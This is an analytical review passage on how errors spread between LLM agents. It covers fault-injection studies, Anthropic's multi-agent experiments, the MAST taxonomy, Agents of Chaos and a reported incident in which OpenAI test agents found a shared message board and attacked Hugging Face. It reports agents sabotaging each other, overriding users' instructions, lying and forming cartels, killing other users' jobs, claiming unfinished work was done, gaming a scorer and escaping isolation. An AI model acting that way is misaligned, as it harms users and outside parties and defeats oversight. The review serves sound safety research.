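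The extra connection mainly prevented visible failures. In a matched comparison with the chain, it cut the overall failure rate from 94.6% to 32.1%, but silent failures fell only from 17.6% to 16.6% of runs. Silent failures therefore rose from under a fifth of all failures to more than half. A developer who saw the overall improvement might relax the checks, even though the remaining failures were harder to notice.

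Changing the model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs, while adding the extra connection rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. This suggests that many agents failed because they lacked good evidence rather than because they judged poorly, although the three models may not represent what the strongest ones can do. Asking for the evidence again helped only if the fault did not affect the new copy. In the chain, protection that included such a request rescued all 18 test runs when the fault affected only the original message, but none of 18 when it also affected the replacements.

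### Why MAS-FIRE found communication faults mild

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about faulty communication. They injected 15 types of fault into three systems running GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, then measured how many of its previously solved tasks each system could still solve. MetaGPT, a coding system, still solved more than 93% of them under communication faults, the least harmful category.

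The two experiments use "communication fault" for different things.

| Fault | Zhou and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Message lost, late or outdated | Yes | No |
| Required information missing | Yes | Yes, classed as a fault inside an agent |
| Content changed to something false | Yes | Yes, classed as a fault inside an agent |
| Message repeated | Only in a test of protections | Yes, in MetaGPT only |
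| Message returned to its sender or sent to the wrong agents | No | Yes, in MetaGPT only |
| Roles or task instructions altered | No | Yes |

All the communication faults in MAS-FIRE change who receives a message or how often, not its content. MetaGPT's software filters out duplicate and irrelevant messages before an agent has to process them. The 93% figure is therefore good evidence that the filter works, but it doesn't show that agents can recognise a bad message.

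False content did far more damage. Jia and colleagues replaced facts in an agent's output before it reached its recipient, a fault they class as hallucination. MetaGPT then kept 45% of its successes with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. These figures are more relevant to cascades than the 93%, even though they appear under a different heading.

MAS-FIRE also includes a fault called Blind Trust, in which the researchers instruct agents to accept everything a particular agent provides as absolute truth. It therefore doesn't test whether agents accept errors uncritically without being told to. Under this instruction, MetaGPT failed every task it had previously solved. Table-Critic, whose agents check and revise answers about tables, kept 71% of its successes with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6% with GPT-5, which Jia and colleagues attribute to GPT-5 following instructions more strictly.

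These results show that ordering agents to trust one another can be disastrous, but not how trusting agents are without the order. Telling agents to believe a colleague should do little harm when the colleague is right, and MetaGPT with GPT-5 normally solved 99% of its tasks. Its collapse must therefore depend on false information that the agents also received, or on some other effect of the altered prompt.

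### Reporting whether the agent could have known

A study of errors passing between agents should state the share of runs in which the receiving agent could have detected the fault before using it. It should count agents that already had contrary evidence separately from those that could have looked it up, and give an adoption rate for each group. For the procurement agent, the researchers would report how often it already had the order history, how often it could have opened the history but didn't, and how often it ordered for 105,000 units in each case. If a group contains no runs, the study has no result for it, however high the overall adoption rate is.

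The percentage needs to appear with its denominator, which later writers easily omit. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites Zhou and colleagues as finding that, "across 29,000 executions", 21% of failures produced no immediate signal, but the 21% is a share of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records.

Sorting runs this way takes some care. He et al. had three people independently label 120 runs, with a fourth settling disagreements. In 111 of the 120, their automatic labels matched the final human label on whether the agent had adopted the fault. An adapted version of AgentRx, a general tool for diagnosing agent failures, found 93% of adoptions when evidence of the fault had come before the adoption, but only 9% when no such evidence ever came. Researchers who relied on it would miss most of the adoptions where the agent had no evidence of the fault, and would overstate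 agents' tendency to ignore evidence.

Experimenters can avoid part of this work by randomly choosing which agents receive the contrary evidence along with the faulty message. They then know in advance which agents had the evidence, and can measure its effect by comparing how often the two groups adopt the error. Random assignment keeps differences between agents that choose to look for evidence and agents that don't from biasing the comparison.

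## Live agents in shared environments: Anthropic's experiments of August 2026

Researchers who inject a fault choose in advance what will go wrong, so they learn less about the failures that arise on their own when agents share a server, a code repository or a queue. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments that put groups of Claude agents in such settings.

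Few of the resulting failures were clearly cascades. Some arose because every agent ran on the same model, and others because the agents had conflicting instructions or each had only some of the facts. The evidence also varies in strength, because some findings come from repeated trials and others from memorable single runs.

| Experiment | Repetitions reported | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | 120 episodes per model | 98% of Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce |
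| Scattered facts | 400 episodes per model | Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, other groups 17% to 36% |
| One lying source | Not stated | Newer models were harder to mislead |
| Choice of branch name | One run of 30 agents | 18 agents chose the same name |
| Shared job queue | One run described | 2.4 million requests, 117 accepted |
| Search for vulnerabilities | One group run per model | 266 found by the Mythos Preview group, 21 by independent agents |

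### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In the first experiment, three copies of one model had to rewrite the same program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. At the start, none had been told that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours.

Agents on every model tested soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

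Anthropic sorted the episodes into those that ended by force (one agent locked the others out), by passivity (all but one gave up) or by truce (all three agreed on a way to stop), and those that never settled. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended by truce.

In 120 episodes, 98% means 118 truces, or possibly 117. The simplest 95% confidence interval, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly this close to 100%. For 118 truces, it runs from 96.0% to an impossible 100.6%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

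[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96.

The range is 94.1% to 99.5% for 118 truces and 92.9% to 99.1% for 117. Mythos 5 might therefore fail to reach a truce in as few as 1 in 200 episodes or as many as 1 in 14.

That interval covers only the variation between repeats of the server scenario. Agents that conflict over a budget might behave quite differently, and we could not find out by running the server scenario more times.

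Agents can also do damage before they reach a truce. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent ended the conflict by force, and the agents later reversed this and made peace. A company would want to know how much damage the agents did before the truce, as well as how the episode ended.

Some of the settlements were questionable too. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions. At most one user could have got what they wanted, but the agents decided which one instead of leaving that to the users. Other truces ended more sensibly, when the agents asked a human to intervene.

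The escalation resembles a cascade, because one agent's sabotage makes another agent fail, and the victim may retaliate. However, the contradictory instructions gave all three agents a reason to fight, and because they ran on the same model, they were likely to respond in the same way. To measure how far sabotage itself spreads, researchers could replace one agent with a script that either deletes the others' work once or leaves it alone. If the two live agents attack each other more often when the script deletes their work, the deletion caused some of those attacks.

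### Trusting a liar and ignoring a colleague

Two more experiments tested how agents judge information from others. In one, a listener made 10 to 15 decisions per episode, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

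As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Anthropic compared the models with two rules: trusting every scout, and excluding the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. The second rule is a fair standard because it uses only evidence the listener already has, much like counterevidence before first use in SSCBench. Because the scouts were scripted, the experiment could measure whether one agent believed a lie but not whether the lie then spread.

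The other experiment used a "hidden profile", a task in which a group can find the right answer only by pooling what its members know. Groups of four agents chose between two options in areas such as hiring and property. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

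A majority of the agents chose the better option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 and in 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time, so the models could evaluate the evidence once it was in one place.

The lowest scores are worse than chance. If all four agents tossed coins, the better option would get the three or more votes needed for a majority in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%. With 400 episodes, the 95% interval for a score of 17% is about 14% to 21%, all below that level.

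All four agents started with the same misleading evidence, so they could have reached the wrong answer without it spreading from one to another. That evidence was a common cause of their error, which the discussion did not correct. Secret votes before the discussion would show whether there was also a cascade. If agents voted correctly at first and switched to the wrong option after hearing from the others, the discussion caused some of the error.

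Greater scepticism would protect the listener from the liar, but it could make the groups' decisions worse. Suppose an agent rejects 20% of the claims that only one source makes, whether they are true or false. It believes 80% of the lies and ignores 20% of the decisive facts. If it rejects 80% instead, it believes 20% of the lies but ignores 80% of the decisive facts. When lies and decisive facts are equally common, it misjudges half of these claims in both cases.

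To do better on both tasks, the agent has to distinguish claims that others contradict from claims that others can't confirm. When a scout lied, other scouts had seen the same thing and reported something else. In the hidden-profile groups, the other members lacked the decisive fact, so their silence was not evidence against it. An agent that asked who could have known about a claim would have a reason to reject the scout's lie and accept the decisive fact. Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

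The groups' main problem may be that agents don't share what they know, rather than that they mistrust each other. If an agent never mentions its decisive fact, the others can't use it, even if they trust that agent. Counting how often agents shared these facts, and how often the others changed their minds as a result, would separate the two explanations.

### When every agent has the same idea

In an early version of a game-building experiment, 30 agents using the same model started work at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work in the code repository, and called it "mvp-game-loop".

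This looks like a common-cause failure. If the model has a 60% chance of choosing that name in this situation, about 18 of 30 agents would choose it even if they never communicated. The agents can be statistically independent and still collide, because they all have the same preference. Researchers could check this by giving each agent its own repository, where it couldn't see the other agents' choices.

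The job queue is harder to classify. Agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

The agents' shared strategy is a common cause. But an overload could also involve a cascade, if one agent's requests crowd out the others' and those agents respond by sending more. Anthropic does not report whether this happened. A test could limit one agent to one request a minute and check whether the others then sent fewer requests.

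The number of requests is also a poor measure of the damage. At 30 requests a second, one program would send 2.4 million in about 22 hours, and ten programs would do so in just over two. Most of these requests must have been repeats. The damage depends on how many jobs the system could have completed. If it had room for only 120, the requests did almost no damage, but if it had room for 10,000, they wasted almost all of its capacity.

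The agents also made similar decisions when they competed. Anthropic placed three to eight of them in a pricing game where each tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without one still matched one another's prices to the penny using a public list. The list also connected the agents by showing them one another's prices, so the result doesn't show whether they copied one another or reasoned their way to the same price. Hiding the list would help separate these explanations.

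Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different contexts and probably different developers. These examples show how identical agents can fail together, but they aren't estimates of how often a mixed group would.

### Why 266 to 21 is not a fair score

Anthropic also tested whether cooperation helps agents find security vulnerabilities. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to search 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

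With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21. However, the group used about four times as many tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), and about half of its findings were outside the core directories where the independent agents had been told to look.

| | Coordinated group | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
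| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Found per million tokens, all code | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Found per million tokens, core directories | About 4.9 | 3.2 |

The lead of almost 13 to 1 shrinks to about 3 to 1 after adjusting for tokens, and to about 1.5 to 1 within the core directories. Anthropic calls the yields within those directories comparable. This is reasonable because, with only 21 findings, the independent agents' true rate could be anywhere from about 2.0 to 4.9 per million tokens.

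The adjustment understates how productive the group was in the core directories, because it divides the group's findings there by all its tokens, including those spent on other code. On the other hand, the group's roughly threefold lead across all the code may come from the freedom to look in easier places rather than from cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's summary that the numbers of vulnerabilities were similar after adjusting for tokens is true only of the core directories.

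A fairer test would run the same 45 agents twice, with the same instructions, budget and freedom to search, and switch off the forum in one run. The difference in results would measure the value of communication.

The unequal search area made the group look better than it was. In a study of cascades, the same mistake could make a group look fragile, because if connected agents worked on harder tasks than the single agent they were compared with, their extra failures could look like errors spreading between them.

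Anthropic describes the two methods as largely complementary because they had only 12 findings in common. But those 12 were more than half of what the independent agents found. Their results would add only nine vulnerabilities to the group's, or about 3%.

### Tests with other developers' models

All the agents in these experiments were versions of Claude. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios. It compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. Only some of the teams could exchange messages. Each arrangement was usually run for 20 episodes per scenario. The study isn't fully independent of Anthropic, because it was part of the company's fellowship programme and two of the authors work there.

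Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four environments. In one, agents shared a limited computing budget, and Paliskara and colleagues scored the value of finished jobs as a share of the best possible result. With Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64%, the team with messages 30%, and the team without them 7%. Messages helped considerably, but not enough to make up for splitting the work.

In a simulated clinic, messages had the opposite effect for the same model. The agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar and rebook the patients they displaced. Opus 5 teams succeeded for 81.0% of patients without direct messages and 69.5% with them, a difference of 11.5 percentage points (95% interval 9.0 to 14.0). The message channel was the difference between the two kinds of team, so this comparison is much better evidence that a connection can cause failures than one between a team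 and a single agent. However, the agents without direct messages still shared patient notes and a calendar, so they were not isolated.

In the clinic, GPT-5.6 Sol's team was only 4 points behind its coordinator when each patient's information arrived in one call, but 36 points behind when the information was spread over several calls. For Opus 5, the gap was 12 to 14 points in both conditions, so spreading out the information cannot explain most of it.

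In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's team failed a patient whose information was scattered, a single agent had all the facts about the patient's urgency by the end, but the team didn't act on them. Instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call raised the team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%.

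In the computing environment, GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other agents' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per episode on average, and Opus 5 agents never did. A Claude model judged whether there had been consent, so a human check would make the comparison between developers more convincing. Episodes with this interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario, because sacrificing one user's job can free resources for a more valuable job. Measuring only the group's score would therefore miss the harm to that user.

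The remedies also differed between environments. Adding a team leader helped agents share the computing budget. For group food orders and bookings, Paliskara and colleagues found that requiring agents to read their messages before committing fixed more failed orders than rerunning them unchanged, so luck on a second attempt doesn't fully explain the improvement.

### Large changes between model generations

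The game-building experiment shows how quickly such results can go out of date. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents create an online fantasy game in 12 hours, using five Claude models and three sets of instructions. It counted how many of the agents' pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) became part of the game.

With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both merged few of them. The agents abandoned many that conflicted with one another. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files. Changing the instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad.

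Larger groups merged a smaller share of their changes, but that alone isn't a sign of cascading failures. Ten agents form 45 pairs that could make conflicting changes, while 80 agents form 3,160, so conflicts would increase even if the chance of a conflict between any two agents stayed the same.

Agents that avoid shared files have fewer of these conflicts and are less likely to pass errors to each other, but they also lose much of the benefit of working together. A low failure rate could therefore mean that a model handles shared work well or that its agents share very little work. A study needs to measure how much the agents interact to distinguish between the two.

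Newer models are not better in every respect. Mythos-class agents often locked their rivals out before making peace, and Anthropic observes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, after Anthropic introduced training to resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels and threaten rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a business competition between agents. Anthropic blamed this training together with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which was trained without either.

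A measured failure rate therefore applies to a particular version of a model, and developers would need to repeat the tests for each new version. The Cooperative AI Foundation found that developers rarely publish such tests. The only multi-agent evaluations in the system cards, the documents in which developers report how they tested a model, were Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests for Opus 5.

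## Failures observed without a control: MAST, Agents of Chaos and the Hugging Face incident

Researchers who inject an error, or send one attack by several routes, know what they changed and can trace its effect. Others have watched groups of agents at work and recorded what went wrong. They can discover failures nobody would have thought to inject, but they usually can't tell whether one agent's failure caused another's.

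Three sources describe failures observed without a control, and they support different conclusions. MAST classifies the failures in more than 1,600 recorded runs. Agents of Chaos, a two-week laboratory exercise, shows that certain failures can happen. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a real event involving hundreds of agents, but nobody knows what the same agents would have done if they had been unable to communicate.

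### Fourteen kinds of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The first version covered just over 200 tasks. By October 2025 the researchers had collected more than 1,600 traces (complete records of runs) from seven frameworks, including AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev, in which the agents play the staff of a software company.

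MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories. The first covers failures of system design, such as repeating finished steps or not knowing when to stop. The second, "inter-agent misalignment", includes ignoring another agent's input and withholding information. The third covers failures of verification, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that inter-agent misalignment made up 36.94% of the failures in an earlier version of the data. This figure doesn't measure how many failures spread. An agent that ignores another agent's message may spoil only its own work, and a failure can spread even when communication works perfectly. In the factory example, the only fault is a wrong forecast. The procurement agent reads it, accepts it and acts on it promptly, without ignoring or withholding anything.

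*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) lists "error propagation through agent chains" among MAST's verification failures, but none of the taxonomy's 14 failure modes has that name or meaning.

A trace also can't show whether one labelled failure caused another. If one agent withholds a customer's deadline and another then schedules the work too late, the second agent might have missed the deadline even if it had known about it. Finding out would require rerunning the task with the deadline passed on to the second agent.

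Studies that collect only failed runs also can't show which behaviours predict failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) builds a newer taxonomy from incorrect answers that several agents reached over several rounds. This is a sensible way to study how a discussion goes wrong, and the paper acknowledges that it leaves out problems in correct runs. But if agents ignored a message in 60% of the failed runs, for example, they might have done so in 60% of the successful runs too, in which case ignoring messages would not predict failure.

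A classification is still useful to someone repairing a system, because it lists failures to look for. It's less useful for forecasting. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a developer can't tell from a system's design which of the 14 failures it is most likely to show.

### What the annotators agreed on

Cemri and colleagues report an agreement of 0.88 between human annotators. The statistic is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that would occur by chance:

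*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters because most failure modes are absent from most traces. If two annotators each mark a mode as present in 10% of traces, they will agree 82% of the time even if they mark traces at random (0.1² + 0.9²). For a kappa of 0.88, they would have to agree on about 97.8% of traces.

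That agreement is high, but it was measured on only 15 traces. Cemri and colleagues used a language model to annotate the full collection, and its agreement with humans was 0.77. In the same example, the human would not have marked about one in five of the failures the model labeled. The labels are good enough to show which problems are common, but small differences between frameworks could come from the annotator.

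Annotators who agree on the kind of failure may still disagree on where it began. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators with experience debugging multi-agent systems named the agent mainly responsible for each failure and the step where it started, the two judgments that a study of cascades depends on. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. These figures come from different traces and can't be compared directly with MAST's.

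Automated judges don't remove the difficulty. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several language models the same outputs, correct answers and failure definitions, and the models still disagreed about the detailed causes of the failures. An experimenter who injects the error already knows where it started.

### Where the figure of 41% to 86.7% comes from

Cemri and colleagues also report the most quoted figure in this literature, failure rates of 41% to 86.7% across the frameworks. These rates come from benchmark tasks in areas such as programming and mathematics. They are not failure rates for systems in production, since the tests involved no company's customers or live operations.

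We can't use the range to rank the frameworks either, because they ran on different benchmarks. A framework might have a high failure rate because its agents coordinate badly or because its benchmark is hard. Without a single-agent baseline, the range also can't show that adding agents caused any failures.

The models are also old. They came from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, released between 2023 and early 2025. Their age could matter a great deal, since Mythos 5 far outperformed older models in Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment. The MAST range is therefore not a sound basis for estimating how often a system built in late 2026 will fail.

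### Two repairs to ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues also changed ChatDev and tested it again with the same underlying model. Defining the agents' roles more clearly raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and checking the program against the task's overall goal raised it by 15.6 points.

These would be valuable gains, but they may rest on very few tasks, since they match three and five extra successes out of 32. If the sample was 32 tasks, there would be considerable doubt about the gains even if no task got worse. McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.25 for three improvements and no losses, and p ≈ 0.06 for five.

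The repairs support the claim that system design matters, but they don't show that errors had been spreading between agents. Better role definitions might help each agent do its own job, and a final check would catch errors whether they came from one agent or several. A test of the cascade explanation would measure whether an agent's mistakes did less damage to the other agents after the repair.

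Cemri and colleagues conclude that better base models won't be enough to fix these failures. Evidence from later experiments is mixed. Zhou and colleagues rescued far more runs by adding a connection than by switching models, but in Anthropic's game-building experiment the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied agents much closer to real use. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to the live agents and tried to break them. The agents ran around the clock with long-term memory, email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, and unrestricted use of a command line. They could also rewrite their own operating instructions.

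The eleven main case studies include agents that obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information and reported finishing work they had not done. Shapira and colleagues also list unsafe practices passing from one agent to another, and agents sharing libellous claims among themselves. They said they aimed to show that such vulnerabilities exist, and one example is enough for that. They did not try to estimate failure rates.

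The study achieves that aim, so a critic can no longer object that these failures occur only in written scenarios. It doesn't show how common they are, because the researchers could keep trying until something broke, and the number of attempts is unknown. Eleven cases in 20 attempts would be much more alarming than eleven in 2,000.

The installation was also unusually exposed to attack. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging and other services. Shapira and colleagues deliberately gave untrusted people direct access to the agents, against OpenClaw's security guidance, and describe the result as a "homebrewed" system. Many hobbyists may do the same, but a company that follows the guidance would face fewer of these attacks.

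The way the agents were grouped makes it hard to identify a cascade. Four agents, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, shared one Discord server and ran on Kimi K2.5. Two others, Doug and Mira, shared another server and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. So any two agents that could easily influence each other also ran on the same model. If Ash adopted an unsafe practice and Flux later did too, Flux might have copied Ash, or both might have responded the same way to the same researchers because they ran on the same model. Mixing the models on each server would have helped to separate these explanations.

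People also started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used the features that would have let them act on their own. Because the agents usually waited for a human to tell them what to do next, an error couldn't travel far between them.

### How one agent lost its mailbox

Shapira and colleagues warn that small conceptual mistakes can grow into irreversible actions. Their first case study lets us check this claim in some detail, although it involved only one agent.

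A researcher named Natalie, who was not Ash's owner, asked Ash to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed, but then revealed that the secret existed, though not the password itself. Natalie asked Ash to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, because nobody had finished setting up the account. When she kept pressing, Ash proposed resetting the whole email account as a "nuclear" option. She approved, and did so again when Ash asked for confirmation. Ash then ran the reset and lost access to its own mail, with no reliable check that the secret was gone.

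The damage grew at each step. Natalie's request followed from Ash's indiscretion, so that first mistake contributed to the loss of the mailbox. But at least three other things were necessary: the deletion tool was missing, Natalie persisted, and Ash accepted a stranger's authority over its owner's email. If Ash had had a deletion tool, the same indiscretion might have led to the loss of only one email.

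These failures compounded within one agent and through a person, so the case is not evidence that one agent's failure makes another agent fail.

A smaller problem from the same study suggests how such a cascade could start. The researchers told an agent to check its email and reply when appropriate, but it kept answering messages it had already answered. If two agents with this fault wrote to each other, every reply could prompt another. Experimenters could easily test this by pairing a faulty agent with another agent, then with a mailbox that never replies, and counting the messages in each case.

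### Over a thousand agents on a message board

The incident at OpenAI involved far more agents and far less human direction. In July 2026, the company was testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified flaw to break into software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but some found a shared internal system where they could leave messages for one another.

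METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

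OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, operating under reduced safeguards. METR estimates that roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on this model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Much of the attack stemmed from a false belief about how answers were scored. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out the answers that the automated scorer expected. But they thought the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way, so they did not simply submit them. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. The agents therefore spent days on a nonexistent problem, and many attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn more about the scorer.

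Agents certainly passed this error on in messages, and it appears to have spread until it caused serious damage. The agent that founded the board told its successor that the scorer was strict. But agents had also read a common source for this belief, a published paper about ExploitGym that described such a check. An agent that had read it and never seen the board could have reached the same wrong conclusion.

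### A fatal experiment and a false forecast

A smaller episode is closer to a textbook cascade. On 9 July, one agent reported that its working environment had crashed and restarted, and asked whether others could make this happen on purpose. Another agent urged a third, named 53927, to try, while the rest watched the board. 53927 announced its experiment and then stopped posting. Over the next ten minutes, other agents posted increasingly worried messages and finally warned everyone not to repeat the test. 53927's transcript ends right after the experiment.

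The request very likely caused this agent's failure, because 53927 announced that it would do what the other agent had asked. The failure then stopped spreading, at least for a while, because the board also carried the warning. METR found that agents became much more careful about forcing restarts.

Agents also acted on one another's mistaken forecasts. After two large waves of restarts, one agent predicted that another would follow at a similar interval. It convinced other agents to hurry their plans, but no wave arrived at the predicted time. In an earlier case, other agents quickly debunked a similar prediction. Either episode alone would give a misleading picture of how gullible the group was. METR does not report what share of false claims other agents adopted, which is needed to measure a cascade rate.

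### The agents that found the board were already unusual

METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined it. A natural conclusion is that agents are extremely susceptible to peer pressure.

However, the agents that found the board were not a random sample, because they had usually received an impossible task and begun looking for a way to cheat. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the required way. The agent that founded the board had also been looking for ways to cheat before it left its first message. In at least some cases, then, misbehaviour came before contact with other agents, so the selection problem is more than theoretical.

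If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of them, and the 700 attackers at most 3.5%. The 90% figure applies to a small group of agents already self-selected for their willingness to look where they weren't supposed to.

METR's evidence can't be used to correct for this selection. OpenAI found most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts by searching for agents that had interacted with the board, and selected an earlier set by looking for signs of the intrusion. This was the right way to reconstruct the attack, but it left out the agents needed for a comparison.

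Shared tendencies explain part of what happened. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the internal system with a fresh copy, which erased the messages from an earlier board. OpenAI restarted the tests the next day, and agents were leaving messages for one another again by the afternoon of 8 July. They can't have learned to do this from the erased messages. More likely, the same models, facing the same tasks and shared system, reached the same idea.

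Personal mailboxes are a second example. METR found that one agent created a mailbox for itself and that another apparently came up with the same idea independently about five hours later. The earliest clear copying METR found came after that, when an agent inspected another agent's mailbox and created a similar one. Without the agents' recorded reasoning, an observer might have concluded that the second mailbox was also a copy.

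The tendency also predated the July board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. According to METR, OpenAI has described agents using unauthorised boards in training since May. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives an official start date of 26 June, but almost everything it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore can't show how the tendency arose.

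### Signs that the board changed what agents did

Participation among agents on the board rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90% after one agent announced a way into a Hugging Face server early on 11 July. The 533 agents had been on the board for hours beforehand, so each can be compared with its own earlier behaviour. Selection doesn't explain the timing, because a fixed willingness to misbehave can't account for a sudden change in the same agents. They might have turned to Hugging Face anyway as their budgets ran out, but they had started at different times and would not all have done so on the same morning.

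This is good evidence that the board increased participation, but it doesn't show how. The announcement gave the other agents a means of attack, which they might have used just as readily if they had found it alone. The board may also have made the attack seem more acceptable or more useful. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

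METR looked at the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
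| Restarting the target software | 25 |
| Helping peers or returning a favour | 21 |

Most of these agents seem to have joined because they expected to learn something useful, and only a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. That fits agents spreading word of an opportunity better than it fits agents passing on orders. But an agent's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, did the sorting, and METR did not have time to check it carefully. METR also found that the model sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was analysing.

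Peer influence sometimes restrained agents instead. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the plan after another vetoed it as social engineering. Another agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to take part. These cases were rare, and METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

### The missing comparison

To measure the board's effect, researchers would need similar agents without access to it. They would give every group the same mix of models, impossible tasks and budgets, choose at random which groups could use the board, and run everything inside a sealed simulation. If nearly as many isolated agents as connected ones attacked outside systems, the main problem would be the agents' own tendencies, and isolating them from each other would not solve it. If hardly any isolated agents did, the board would account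 for most of the attacks.

A third condition could separate the effect of having the means to attack from the effect of being persuaded by other agents. Agents in this condition would find the same technical discovery in a file, with no sign that anyone else was using it. If they attacked as often as agents on a live board, access to the discovery would be enough to explain the behaviour.

The experimenters would have to assign whole groups of agents to conditions and count each group as one observation. Agents on one board read the same announcements and respond to one another, so 700 attackers on one board are far from 700 independent results. The July incident therefore provides only one observation of how a message board affects a population of agents.

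OpenAI's existing records might allow a weaker comparison. Some agents on the board discovered others working on the same task. If other copies of those tasks went to agents that never found the board, investigators could compare how often each group tried to reach outside systems. This would control for differences between tasks, but the agents that found the board might have been more persistent to begin with.

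METR could not have run the full experiment because OpenAI had deactivated the main model and restricted access to it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents. That access would have let METR replay the morning of 11 July without the announcement.

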